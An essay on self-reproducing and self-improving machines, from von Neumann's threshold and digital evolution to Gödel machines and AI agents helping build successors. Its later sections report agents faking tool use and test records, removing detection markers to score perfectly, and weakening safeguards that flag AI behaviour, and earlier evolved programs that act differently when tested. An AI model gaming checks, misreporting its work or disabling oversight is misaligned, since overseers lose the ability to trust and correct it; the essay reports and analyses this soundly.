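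Marshall's argument still answers the main reason for accepting Hall's principle. The extra complexity need not come from the parent machine, because it can also come from the surroundings. Each time one variant runs out of fuel and another does not, the surviving population becomes better suited to the places where fuel is found. Marshall expected this process to produce machines that cooperate, exchange ideas and feel sympathy, but he offered no evidence that it would go that far.

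### Von Neumann's threshold

In his 1949 lectures, von Neumann said that a person could switch between two states of mind within a minute and find opposite conclusions obvious. Organisms clearly make others as complex as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become much more complex. Machine tools, however, are more complicated than the parts they make. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it, plus rules for building, which gives a reason for Hall's principle that the builder should always be the more complex of the two.

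Von Neumann used "complexity" to mean how difficult and involved a machine's tasks can be, not how intricate the machine looks. He admitted that the idea was vague and that nobody could define it properly before studying some good examples. He pointed out that physicists had studied simple mechanical and heat systems for a long time before they arrived at the right concepts of energy and entropy.

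He argued that both conclusions are right, but for machines of different sizes. Below a certain level of complexity, machines can make only simpler machines. Above it, they can make equal or more complex ones, and the process can become "explosive". He based this on the design that combines a constructor (A), a copier (B) and a controller (C). A machine large enough to contain all three can build whatever its tape describes, and the tape can describe a machine with more parts than the one reading it.

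He had no good estimate of the threshold, but guessed that it was in the millions of parts, assuming one or two dozen simple kinds of part. His later grid design was smaller, at about 200,000 squares, although a square is hard to compare with a floating girder.

Penrose's hooked pair of wooden blocks has only two parts, yet it makes another pair exactly as complex as itself, so the threshold does not hold for all machines, even with a fixed list of parts. The blocks cannot, however, make something more complex. Von Neumann's argument is more convincing as an account of what is sufficient for complexity to grow than as proof that nothing smaller would be enough.

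### A change that breeds true

If the tape also describes a device, D, that plays no part in reproduction, the offspring has D even though its parent did not. A machine can therefore build something more complex than itself. But the plan for D was already on the parent's tape, so the lineage can gain a new ability only if the tape changes.

Suppose D is an arm for collecting parts, and the tape gives its length in girders as the binary number 100, which is four. A stray side girder sticks to the tape and turns 100 into 110, which is six. The parent keeps its old arm, but it copies the altered tape, builds its offspring from one copy and gives the offspring the other. The offspring therefore has a six-girder arm and a tape with the new length, so all later generations inherit the longer arm. Reproduction still works because A, B and C are unchanged. The longer arm may also reach parts that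 other machines cannot.

Now suppose the accident affects the description of C instead, and deletes the instruction to start A. The parent's own controller still works, so the parent builds a complete offspring. When the offspring starts to reproduce, it copies its tape and then stops, because its controller lacks the instruction to start the constructor, and the line ends.

The effect of an accident also depends on when it happens. If the copier makes a mistake in only one of its two copies and the constructor follows that copy, the offspring has an altered arm but a correct tape, so the change disappears in the next generation. If the offspring receives the faulty copy instead, its arm is normal and the alteration first appears in its own offspring.

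Von Neumann thought that random changes would mostly be lethal, as they seemed to be in nature. Some changes to A, B or C could be harmless, and one might even make the copier faster, but changes to D are the safest for the lineage. The physicist Freeman Dyson made a similar point about organisms in 1979, in a passage that *From Idea to Reality* quotes. He wrote that evolution does not have to redesign the basic biochemical machinery, because it can modify and extend the genetic instructions.

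Von Neumann left open whether his machines would evolve towards greater complexity or efficiency, partly because "efficiency" needed a better definition. He noticed that machines multiplying on his grid would eventually collide and compete for space, and he suggested that such conflicts might produce natural selection.

### Numbers, worms and parasites

Nils Aall Barricelli (1912–1993), a Norwegian-Italian researcher, was the first person to try artificial evolution on a computer. In 1953 he worked night shifts on the computer of von Neumann's group at Princeton. Unlike von Neumann, he started with elements that could already reproduce, because he wanted to see how they would evolve.

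He had begun by hand on graph paper, with a row of squares that were empty or held whole numbers. At each step, a positive number copied itself that many squares to the right, and a negative number did the same to the left. A 3 in square 10 and a −2 in square 15 would both land in square 13, and the rules would put a different number there as a mutation.

These numbers reproduced, mutated and competed for space, and the population settled into a stable state. But Barricelli saw that they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers", however many mutations occurred. Reproduction and inherited variation were not enough to make them more complex, because a number had no parts to add to or rearrange.

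Barricelli then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with help from another number at a particular place nearby, which meant that groups of numbers had to spread together. He called these groups symbioorganisms, and saw them repair damage, exchange material and act as parasites. Dominant kinds replaced one another over thousands of generations. He made successful kinds compete, and concluded that evolution had improved their ability to survive.

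In experiments in 1959 and 1960, Barricelli had his symbioorganisms play Tac Tix, a two-player game, to decide which would get a disputed square. A fixed rule translated part of each symbioorganism into a playing strategy. In several runs a growing share of them played with some skill, but other runs showed no improvement, and in at least one a parasite kept its host from getting better. Because the rule was fixed, a symbioorganism could evolve a new strategy but not a new way to affect its surroundings. In 1987 Barricelli suggested letting them evolve structures such as membranes, but he left the experiments to others.

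In 1960 Fred Stahl tried something closer to a living population. *Afterword* counts his work among the most significant early cases. His creatures were short programs that moved through a computer's memory, ate any non-zero numbers they found, and copied themselves once they had eaten enough. In one run a sterile mutant ate the only fertile creature, which ended reproduction. This shows that one accident can destroy every successful variant in a small population. Stahl concluded that interesting results would need much more memory and much longer runs.

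About 30 years later, the American ecologist Thomas Ray had enough computing power for populations of thousands. His system, Tierra, began with an 80-instruction program that he had written to copy itself. Its descendants mutated and competed for memory and processor time. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost their own copying code and used their neighbours' instead. Other programs then evolved resistance to them. Cotler and colleagues mention that symbiosis also arose.

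The relationships between Ray's programs became more complex, but the programs often became shorter. One descendant could copy itself with only 22 instructions. A shorter program takes less time to copy, so selection removes extra instructions unless they bring some advantage.

### Programs that nobody wrote

Ray wrote Tierra's first ancestor, just as someone would have had to build Marshall's first machine. Other researchers have left this step to chance. Andrew Pargellis obtained self-copying programs from random instructions in the 1990s, and in 2024 a group led by Blaise Agüera y Arcas at Google did the same with an extremely small programming language called BFF. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) finds the result quite close to Barricelli's, because in both systems self-copying structures arise from local interactions without anyone designing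 them.

The BFF system begins with a "soup" of random strings, each 64 bytes long. The computer repeatedly picks two strings, joins them end to end, runs the result as one program and separates the halves. The program can overwrite parts of itself as it runs. Sometimes one half comes to contain instructions that copy it over the other half, whatever that half contains, and its copies take over the soup.

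The interactions seemed effective at finding such programs. To check this, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (*BFF*, 2026) built a detector that runs a program beside random partners for five generations and tests whether most of its bytes survive. They then compared the soup with simple random sampling.

| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Pairs interact in the soup | 5 million |
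| Every byte is completely random | 29 million |
| Each byte has an even chance of being an instruction | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because it is the distance between the starts of consecutive strings, so a program can use it to line up a copy. The results were similar for small mutations. When each byte had between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 50 chance of changing at each step, the search found a self-copier after testing 0.5 to 1.9 million programs with the best-tuned mutations, compared with 200 to 950 million with untuned ones.

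Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an unusually powerful way of searching. The comparison puts the soup at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers knew which bytes were instructions and why 64 was useful, whereas the soup started with random bytes. But the experiment separates finding a self-copier from spreading one. Mutation alone can find a self-copier but cannot spread it, because each program changes independently of the others. When the researchers blocked the soup from combining pieces beyond a set limit, self-copiers still appeared but did not take over.

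Von Neumann called the existence of organisms a miracle. But in these soups, a self-copier arises after only thousands or millions of attempts, mostly because the computer already supplies an instruction that copies a byte and a processor to run it. We cannot infer from this result how long a self-reproducing machine of metal parts would take to arise by accident.

### Copying and calculating in 32 bytes

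A program that only copies itself is like von Neumann's machine without a D. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether useful abilities could evolve along with copying. They filled a grid with 524,288 random 32-byte programs for the Z80 processor. The grid had 32 regions, or niches, each with its own polynomial to calculate, such as *x*² + 3*x*. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so harder polynomials need loops of additions.

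A program that gave correct answers for three test numbers was certain to interact with another program, unless it used too many steps, which lowered its chance. A program that failed had a 30% chance. Solving the task did not copy the program, so one that solved it but could not copy itself would eventually be overwritten by a neighbour that could.

The first successful self-copiers used a long chain of instructions, and each pair of instructions copied two bytes. The chain took up all 32 bytes and left no room for arithmetic. As these programs spread, the number of solved tasks fell. A compact kind later replaced them, using a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. It needed only a few bytes, and the number of solved tasks rose as programs filled the free space with calculations.

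The compact copiers also survived mutations better, so they spread even without tasks, though more slowly. When the researchers removed the block-copying instructions, programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. The machinery of reproduction can therefore improve, even though, by von Neumann's reasoning, changes are safest in D.

In a minority of runs, programs evolved to behave differently when they were being tested. One of the processor's registers always held zero during interactions, but during the test it held the test number, which was usually not zero. These programs checked the register and stopped early during the test, which saved steps without interfering with reproduction.

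These programs contradict Hall's principle as a claim about lines of machines, at least in software. Programs that both copied themselves and calculated arose from random bytes, without anyone writing them. People chose the tasks and rewarded success, so the ability to calculate came from something like breeding. People did not breed the programs to copy themselves, because the experiment had no built-in copying to reward, and copying evolved even without tasks.

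### Why growth levels off

Complexity did not keep growing in any of these experiments. Barricelli's first numbers never became more than numbers, Tierra's programs often shrank, and Cicala and colleagues report a limit on what their programs could calculate.

One cause is that a 32-byte program has limited room for arithmetic, and its copying instructions take up some of it. When the researchers made the computer do the copying, the programs solved more of the harder tasks, because they could use all 32 bytes for calculation and could not lose the ability to reproduce.

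Longer plans are harder to copy correctly. If a copier gets one symbol in 10,000 wrong, it copies a plan of 1,000 symbols perfectly about 90% of the time, but a plan of 100,000 symbols only about once in 22,000 attempts. Errors in unimportant symbols do no harm, so the practical limit is less strict. But a line of machines cannot keep a much longer plan unless it copies more accurately or produces many more offspring.

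Complexity can stop growing for lack of intermediate steps, even when there is room for more. Cicala and colleagues gave each of 32 tasks its own isolated population, 32 times larger than a single niche, with the same total computing budget. These populations solved at most the 15 simplest tasks. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. A program may need several new pieces of code before it can calculate a cubic formula, and a half-finished loop may bring it no closer to the right answer.

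Connecting the niches helped much more. When 5% of interactions were with programs drawn from the whole population, code that solved an easy task could spread to a niche with a harder one. Without these interactions, programs solved nothing beyond linear formulas such as 3*x* + 2. When the share was raised to half, they did worse on the harder formulas than at 5%. A sequence of tasks based on the ancestry of successful programs also worked markedly better on quadratic and cubic formulas than one that went from easy to hard.

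A population also stops gaining from new abilities when they bring no further benefit in its environment. Once a program can calculate its niche's formula, it gains nothing from being able to calculate a more complex one. With 64 niches instead of 32, some programs evolved to calculate formulas up to the sixth degree, still in 32 bytes, but people had to choose the additional formulas. In nature, other organisms keep changing what it takes to survive, as Tierra's parasites did for their hosts. Cicala and colleagues suggest that programs might get further if they could cooperate on tasks.

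## Machines that redesign themselves

The programs in the digital soups improved only by accident, and most accidents ruin a program. An engineer improves a machine by working out what is wrong with it and changing the plan. A machine that could do this to its own plan would not have to wait for a lucky copying error. *From Idea to Reality* explains that von Neumann saw self-reproduction and evolution as a way to get machines that could solve hard practical problems, with later generations able to do harder tasks. But in his scheme the improvements came from chance changes to the tape.

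### What changes and what stays fixed

Learning differs from redesign because it leaves the machine's plan unchanged. When Marshall's machine learns to open its fuel door at the sound of a bell, the bands between its wheels tighten, but the wheels and the rule for tightening the bands stay the same. A chess program that adjusts its estimates after every game also learns within a design that its programmers set.

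Improving a tool is different from improving its user. A smith who forges a better hammer does better work, but the smith has not changed. The boundary is harder to draw in software, because when a program writes a better search tool for its own use, the tool can be seen as part of the program or as separate from it. Listing the parts that a system can change is therefore more useful than asking whether the whole system improves itself.

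The most important item on that list is whatever makes the improvements. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that depends on this. At the lowest level, a computer virus rewrites its own code without necessarily getting better at anything. At the next, a program uses a fixed method to get better at a task, and its gains eventually shrink. At the top level, the system also improves its method of improvement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think no system in use has convincingly reached the top level.

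### Myhill's improving machines

The mathematician John Myhill showed in *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* (1964) that a machine can produce a second machine able to prove more theorems, which can produce a third able to prove still more, and so on forever.

The proof uses a discovery that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If a machine can list a set of axioms, and the axioms are consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, then some true statements do not follow from them. One of these is the statement that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. The line of machines then works like this:

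1. The first machine has true axioms for arithmetic and prints the theorems that follow from them.
2. It writes down the statement that its axioms are consistent. It cannot prove this statement, but writing it down is as mechanical as filling in a form.
3. It builds a second machine that has the old axioms and this statement as an extra axiom.
4. The second machine can prove everything the first can, plus the new statement. It then builds a third machine by the same rule.

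Each machine must also pass on the rule and the means of describing itself. It can do this the way von Neumann's machine passes on its tape, by using a description twice.

Von Neumann's parent machine could build a more capable offspring only if its tape already described the extra device, whereas Myhill's parent computes the improvement itself. Myhill's construction disproves the idea that a machine can never make a machine that is better than itself by one exact measure of ability.

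But this measure has little to do with engineering. The thousandth machine may be no faster, cheaper or more reliable than the first, and its extra axioms have little practical use, since anyone who trusts the original axioms already believes they are consistent. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1971 that adding an axiom of this kind makes the proofs of some old theorems much shorter, but those theorems may not be useful to an engineer.

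The machines don't get better at improving machines either, because they all follow the same rule. Someone who knew the rule could instead build one machine that generates all the extra axioms in turn and can prove every theorem that any machine in the line could prove.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good (1916–2009), a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wanted to know what would happen if a machine surpassed people at everything intellectual, including design. His argument, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), has five steps:

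1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better than any person at designing machines.
4. It could therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine could design a better one again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

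Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs more support. Suppose the best machine people can design has an ability of 100 on some scale and is the first ultraintelligent machine. If it designs better than people do, it should be able to design a machine better than itself, with an ability of 101. This reasoning assumes that an ability of 101 is possible and that "people" means the same thing throughout.

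Good compared the machine with each individual person, but it takes thousands of people to create an advanced computer, including those who design the chips and write the software. A machine could surpass every one of them and still be worse than all of them working together. The best reply is that a program is easy to copy, so thousands of copies could work as a team. But identical copies may all overlook a mistake that a team of different people might catch.

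The Australian philosopher David Chalmers defended a more careful version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He added the premise that people will create the machine by an *extendible* method, meaning one that they or the machine can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Writing software is probably extendible. Having children is not, because a child who is cleverer than its parents cannot use the same method more skilfully to have a child who is cleverer still.

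Chalmers's argument also requires that an increase in intelligence bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In support, he noted that Turing was more intelligent than an average person and far more capable of designing a computer.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad replies that such comparisons give little support to the idea of an explosion. Turing and his contemporaries faced the same unsolved problems, whereas later designers face different ones because the easier ideas have already been used, so the same increase in intelligence may produce a smaller improvement. Thorstad also thinks that one slow step, such as running experiments, could delay the rest of the work.

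These objections work well against the fifth step of Good's argument but much less well against the fourth. People have been designing better machines for centuries without becoming noticeably more intelligent. A machine that was better at design than all of them together could probably make at least one further improvement, unless its own design was already near the limit of what is possible. Whether later improvements would get larger or smaller is a separate question.

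### The Gödel machine

Good did not explain how a machine would know that a new design was better. In 2003 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest possible check, a mathematical proof. He called his design a *Gödel machine*.

The machine runs two programs side by side. One does the machine's job, and the other searches for proofs. The builder supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the surroundings and the machine's own software, as well as a *utility function*, a formula for how good each possible outcome is.

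The machine rewrites its software only after the proof searcher has proved that making the rewrite now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. This condition is stricter than requiring the new version to be better than the old one. It prevents the machine from accepting a small improvement that would stop it from finding a larger one later.

A rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher, but not the hardware. For example, the machine might prove that a faster search method would save more time than it took to install. The machine could even rewrite its utility function, but it would judge that rewrite by the old function. If its builder had given it the goal of curing patients, it would adopt a different goal only after proving that this would lead to more cures.

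Useful proofs of this kind are very hard to find, partly because there are so many candidates. With 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible 100-symbol strings, and a proof about a real program would be much longer. A good searcher would skip nearly all the candidates, but the programmers would have to make the first searcher that good.

Some improvements also cannot be proved. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang show that no general procedure can determine whether a change to a program is an improvement. A Gödel machine would ignore any improvement it could not prove, however large.

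The biggest practical difficulty is that the axioms would have to describe the world accurately. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software. The effect of giving the agent a tool for running tests depends on how its language model was trained, and a tool that seems likely to help may suit one system but hinder another. Nobody knows any axioms from which a machine could derive the tool's effect.

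### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. It is a coding agent that edits its own code, starting from a deliberately simple version with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that have high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
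2. The parent examines the records of its own tests and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. It adds the agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

Over 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of handling long texts and a procedure for reviewing work.

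Choosing the highest of many scores exaggerates progress, because some agents score well by luck. But luck cannot explain a rise this large. If 80 agents had all been no better than the first, the luckiest would have scored only about 27% on a test of 200 tasks.

The team also compared the full system with two simpler versions. In one, the original agent did all the editing. The full system did better, which is evidence that later agents had become better at improving agents as well as at passing tests. The other version had no archive, so every new agent had to build on the latest one. The full system did better here too, probably because a feature that lowers the score at first can make a more useful feature possible later.

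The agents changed only the scaffold around their language model, which was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench experiment. They could not change the model itself, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that future agents could also train a new model, but this would take far more computing power.

The fixed model was a serious limit. Anthropic had reported a score of 49% for the same model with a simple human-designed scaffold, so the Darwin Gödel Machine started with a weak scaffold and ended up with one about as good as a human-designed one. In May 2025 Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, which scored about 73% with a similarly simple scaffold. Replacing the model helped more than redesigning the code around it for 80 rounds. The improved scaffolds still helped when the team used them with other models, so their benefits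 were not limited to the original model.

### Making more of the system editable

Several related systems change parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps fixed, or choose the changes differently. The table draws on the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), and the review by Zhang, Yuan and Zhang.

| System | What is different about it |
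|---|---|
| Gödel Agent | It alters its own code while running, including the code that makes the alterations |
| Live-SWE-agent | It improves its own tools while it is working on a problem |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | It favours agents whose descendants do well |
| Hyperagents | They can edit the procedure that they use to modify themselves |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | It changes its evaluators along with its agents |

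The Huxley–Gödel Machine addresses a weakness in using an agent's own score to choose parents. Suppose one agent scores 40% and its descendants score about the same, while another scores 35% but its descendants score 50%. The second is the better parent, but the Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to choose the first until it had tried both.

Hyperagents and the Gödel Agent come closer to Yampolskiy's top level because they can change their method of improvement, but a change may not make the method better. Researchers could test whether it does by giving the old and new versions of the method the same starting agent and computing budget, then comparing the agents they produce.

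### Higher scores without better machines

A system that keeps changes because they raise a score may also keep changes that only defeat the test. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that took part in the Darwin Gödel Machine project, reported in its 2025 announcement that some agents falsely claimed to have used a tool, and that one produced a fake record of tests it had never run. When the researchers tried to get the system to reduce these false reports, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect them.

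The researchers caught this because they could trace every change to the code. Requiring proof would not have prevented it, because a Gödel machine would prove only that a rewrite increases its utility function. If that function penalized detected false reports, removing the detector would be a provable improvement.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes the evaluators, which makes it harder for agents to exploit the faults of a single test. But somebody still has to decide whether the new evaluators are good.

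Agents can also interfere with parts that people meant to keep fixed. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A list of a system's fixed parts should therefore separate those the system cannot change from those it is only told to leave alone.

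People chose the goal in all these cases, but an agent can still redesign itself to meet a goal that people set, just as an engineer who improves an engine to meet a customer's requirements still designs the improvement. The choice of goal does limit what can be concluded from the results, because an agent that gets better at fixing Python faults may be no better at deciding which software is worth writing.

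### Agents that help to build their successors

AI companies do change the language model, and they increasingly use existing models to help develop new ones. People and machines share this redesign, so the agents' share of the work matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) says that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

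Agents had already taken over some routine work. Several teams had held regular sessions to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped its sessions. People still set the research priorities and decided which ideas to pursue and whether to deploy a system. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. People had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

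In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) updated these measurements. The table shows the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help, according to EconoTimes.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success varied widely by task. From August to mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

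OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% could overstate the agents' progress. For example, if agents were given only tasks with a 25% success rate, and researchers then switched 39% of the work to tasks with a 79% success rate, the average would rise to 46% with no change in the agents. There is no evidence that the mix of tasks changed this much.

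The amount of work agents do is also a poor measure of progress. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. Some of that work was probably wasted, since researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment.

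In interviews with OpenAI, researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate important insights about the first stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better at finding ideas. This evidence comes only from interviews, but it suggests that agents had begun to help design new models as well as test them.

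The Rundown AI also reports an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR had no comparison group that worked without AI, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result is still better evidence than hours of use, because METR measured the models that the research produced.

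Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

### A threshold for self-improvement

Many systems stop improving soon after they start. When a language model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers, the gains usually end after a few rounds. Without outside information about which answers are right, the revisions can make the answers worse.

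Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest that self-improvement has a threshold like von Neumann's complexity threshold for reproduction. They propose that a system can keep improving without outside help only if it has enough access to its own workings. They call the ability it needs *introspection*, meaning that the system can simulate its own operation and use the result to choose changes, not that it has inner experience.

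They describe a program with the same structure as von Neumann's machine:

| Part of von Neumann's machine | Part of the self-improving program |
|---|---|
| Constructor | A simulator runs the program that the description specifies |
| Copier | A copier duplicates the description and feeds it to the simulator |
| Controller | A supervisor directs the other two |
| Extra device, D | An extra part scores the simulated run and changes the description |

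The program simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result and produces a modified program, which then does the same. It needs a limit because some programs never finish, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Kleene's theorem guarantees that such a program exists, as it does for programs that print their own text.

The theorem does not guarantee that the modified program will be better, because that depends on how the program scores and changes itself. It also does not rule out continued improvement in other kinds of program. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang therefore present the threshold as a conjecture. They judge that current language models are below it, because the models have incomplete access to their own workings and can do only limited calculation in each pass.

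Improvement often stops, but this is weak evidence for such a threshold because it could have other causes. A model that marks its own answers may have no way to discover a mistake, however well it can simulate itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also point out that models trained on the output of earlier models can lose variety and get worse, and that this would happen even to a system with a perfect model of itself. A better test would be to give similar systems different amounts of access to their own workings and see whether improvement lasts only above a certain level of access.

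A system may also be able to improve its successors without much introspection. People have built better and better computers without understanding how their own brains work. The Darwin Gödel Machine can read the files that make up its scaffold, change them and test the new version. This does not require understanding how the billions of parameters in its language model produce an answer.

An AI company could give an agent the same access to the rest of its system, including the model's parameters, the training software and enough computing power to train and test new versions. Running a copy of the whole system might then count as self-simulation. If so, a company could move a system across the threshold by changing its permissions, without changing its intelligence.

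## How each invention opens the way to others

People were using machines to make better machines long before AI agents began helping to design their successors. James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but for several years nobody could bore him a cylinder round enough to stop steam leaking past the piston. The ironmaster John Wilkinson solved the problem in 1775 with a boring machine based on one he had developed for cannon. The next year, one of the first engines that Watt and his partner installed was blowing air into Wilkinson's furnace, helping to make iron for more machines.

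### Machine tools

Other machine parts needed accurate screws and flat surfaces. On old lathes, the turner held the cutter against the spinning metal by hand, so the result depended on a steady grip. A *slide rest* clamps the cutter to a carriage that moves along a straight guide. The idea was older, but around 1800 the English engineer Henry Maudslay built an all-metal lathe that combined a slide rest with a guide screw. The screw moved the cutter at a constant rate, so the lathe could cut accurate screws, some of which could be used to build better lathes.

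Engineers learned to make things more accurate than their tools by cancelling out the errors that a tool would normally pass on. Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay, explained in 1840 how to make a flat plate without having one to copy. Workers scraped three plates until every pair matched, whichever way round they turned them. Two plates can fit each other perfectly even if one bulges and the other is hollow, but three plates can all fit one another in this way only if they are flat.

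In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Karl Marx pointed out that steam engines existed before anyone made them for a living, just as clothes existed before tailors. Skilled craftsmen had to build the first engines, which he thought gave the factory system "an inadequate foundation". He credited Maudslay's slide rest with replacing the hand itself, not just a tool it held. He thought large industry became self-sufficient only when it used machines to build machines.

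A machine can speed up invention without copying itself. For example, a lathe can make parts for a better drill, which can then make parts for a better engine.

Inventions can also open the way to others by creating a need for them. The steam engine existed from the late seventeenth century, but Marx argued that it caused no industrial revolution until other machines needed it. A spinning jenny worked 12 to 18 spindles at once from the start, and as machines gained more tools, they needed more power than muscles could supply. When millers tried to turn two pairs of millstones with one water wheel, the larger gears overloaded it, which was one reason people began to study friction more carefully.

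The next invention may still take a long time. According to Marx, Watt's patent of 1784 mentioned a steam hammer, but nobody introduced one until about half a century later.

### Tools as added limbs

In July 1865, two years after his letter about machines as a rival species, Butler published "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly "drunken night thoughts"), his article on machines as limbs, in the same newspaper. He wrote that a previous correspondent, in fact Butler himself, was mistaken to treat machines as living things that would triumph over people. He called an umbrella an organ, and a railway train a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

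Each added limb, or tool, changes its owner and therefore what the owner can make next. Butler imagined an ape that carried a stick, gradually came to walk upright, and then found that the stick also worked as a lever. Hands let our ancestors examine more things, so their minds grew, and better minds invented more limbs. Bees have a complicated society but no good way of adding limbs, so they change no faster than their bodies do.

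Butler was probably wrong that tool use came before upright walking. Footprints at Laetoli in Tanzania show that human relatives walked upright about 3.7 million years ago, before the oldest known stone tools. They could have used wooden sticks even earlier, which would have rotted, but there is no evidence that this led them to walk upright. Butler also claimed that Chinese civilisation had stopped changing because its people had stopped inventing, although people in China had printed books for centuries before anyone in Europe did.

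Butler's argument is much stronger when applied to changes in what people know. He wrote that we are "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship", and of the knowledge that printing spread. An engineer who learned from printed books could design machines that an equally clever person without books could not. This feedback works within a lifetime, without bodies or brains having to evolve.

In his 1863 letter, Butler had said people were creating their own successors. As long as people invent the next machines, both articles describe the same events, and calling machines limbs or rivals is mostly a matter of emphasis. The difference matters in practice if machines can do the inventing, because rivals could keep improving after people died, whereas limbs could not.

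### Counting combinations

Inventors often combine existing components, so each new component gives them more to work with. With 100 components there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs. A 101st component adds 100 more, one with each of the others. If larger combinations count too, every new component more than doubles the total, and 100 components allow about 10³⁰ combinations.

The American economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of economic growth on this idea in "Recombinant Growth" (1998). He compared research to plant breeding, in which a successful cross between two varieties can itself be crossed with others. But breeders have to grow each cross to see whether it is any good. Suppose inventors start with 100 components, test each pair once, and find that 1% of pairs make a useful new component. The table shows the number of components, rounded to the nearest ten except in the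 last two rounds.

| Round | Inventors test every new pair | Inventors test at most 10,000 pairs a round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 210 | 210 |
| 3 | 320 | 310 |
| 4 | 620 | 410 |
| 5 | about 2,000 | 510 |
| 6 | about 20,000 | 610 |

With the limit on testing, inventors gain at most 100 components a round, however many untried pairs remain. Weitzman concluded that growth may be limited less by the supply of new ideas than by people's ability to turn them into something usable.

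The fixed 1% is also doubtful, because the number of useful combinations may not grow in proportion to the number of possible ones. Combining a teapot with a bicycle pump, for example, produces nothing useful. If the useful share fell from 1% with 100 components to 0.1% with 1,000, the number of useful pairs would grow only as fast as the number of components.

The economist W. Brian Arthur, in *The Nature of Technology* (2009), argued that every technology is a combination of parts that are themselves technologies. He and Wolfgang Polak had tested this idea with a computer model in 2006. Their program began with one simple logic gate, wired components together at random, and kept any circuit that met a need on a list for use as a component in later circuits. After about 250,000 steps it had made some complicated circuits, including, in some runs, one that adds two eight-digit binary numbers.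 Random guessing would have been hopeless, since there are more than 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ possible functions with as many inputs and outputs as this adder.

When Arthur and Polak took the simpler needs off the list, the program failed to meet the complicated ones. Having many combinations therefore helps only if useful steps lead through them, as with the programs that learned to calculate polynomials. Arthur and Polak wrote the list themselves, but Arthur argued that in real economies new technologies add to it, as the car did by creating a need for petrol stations.

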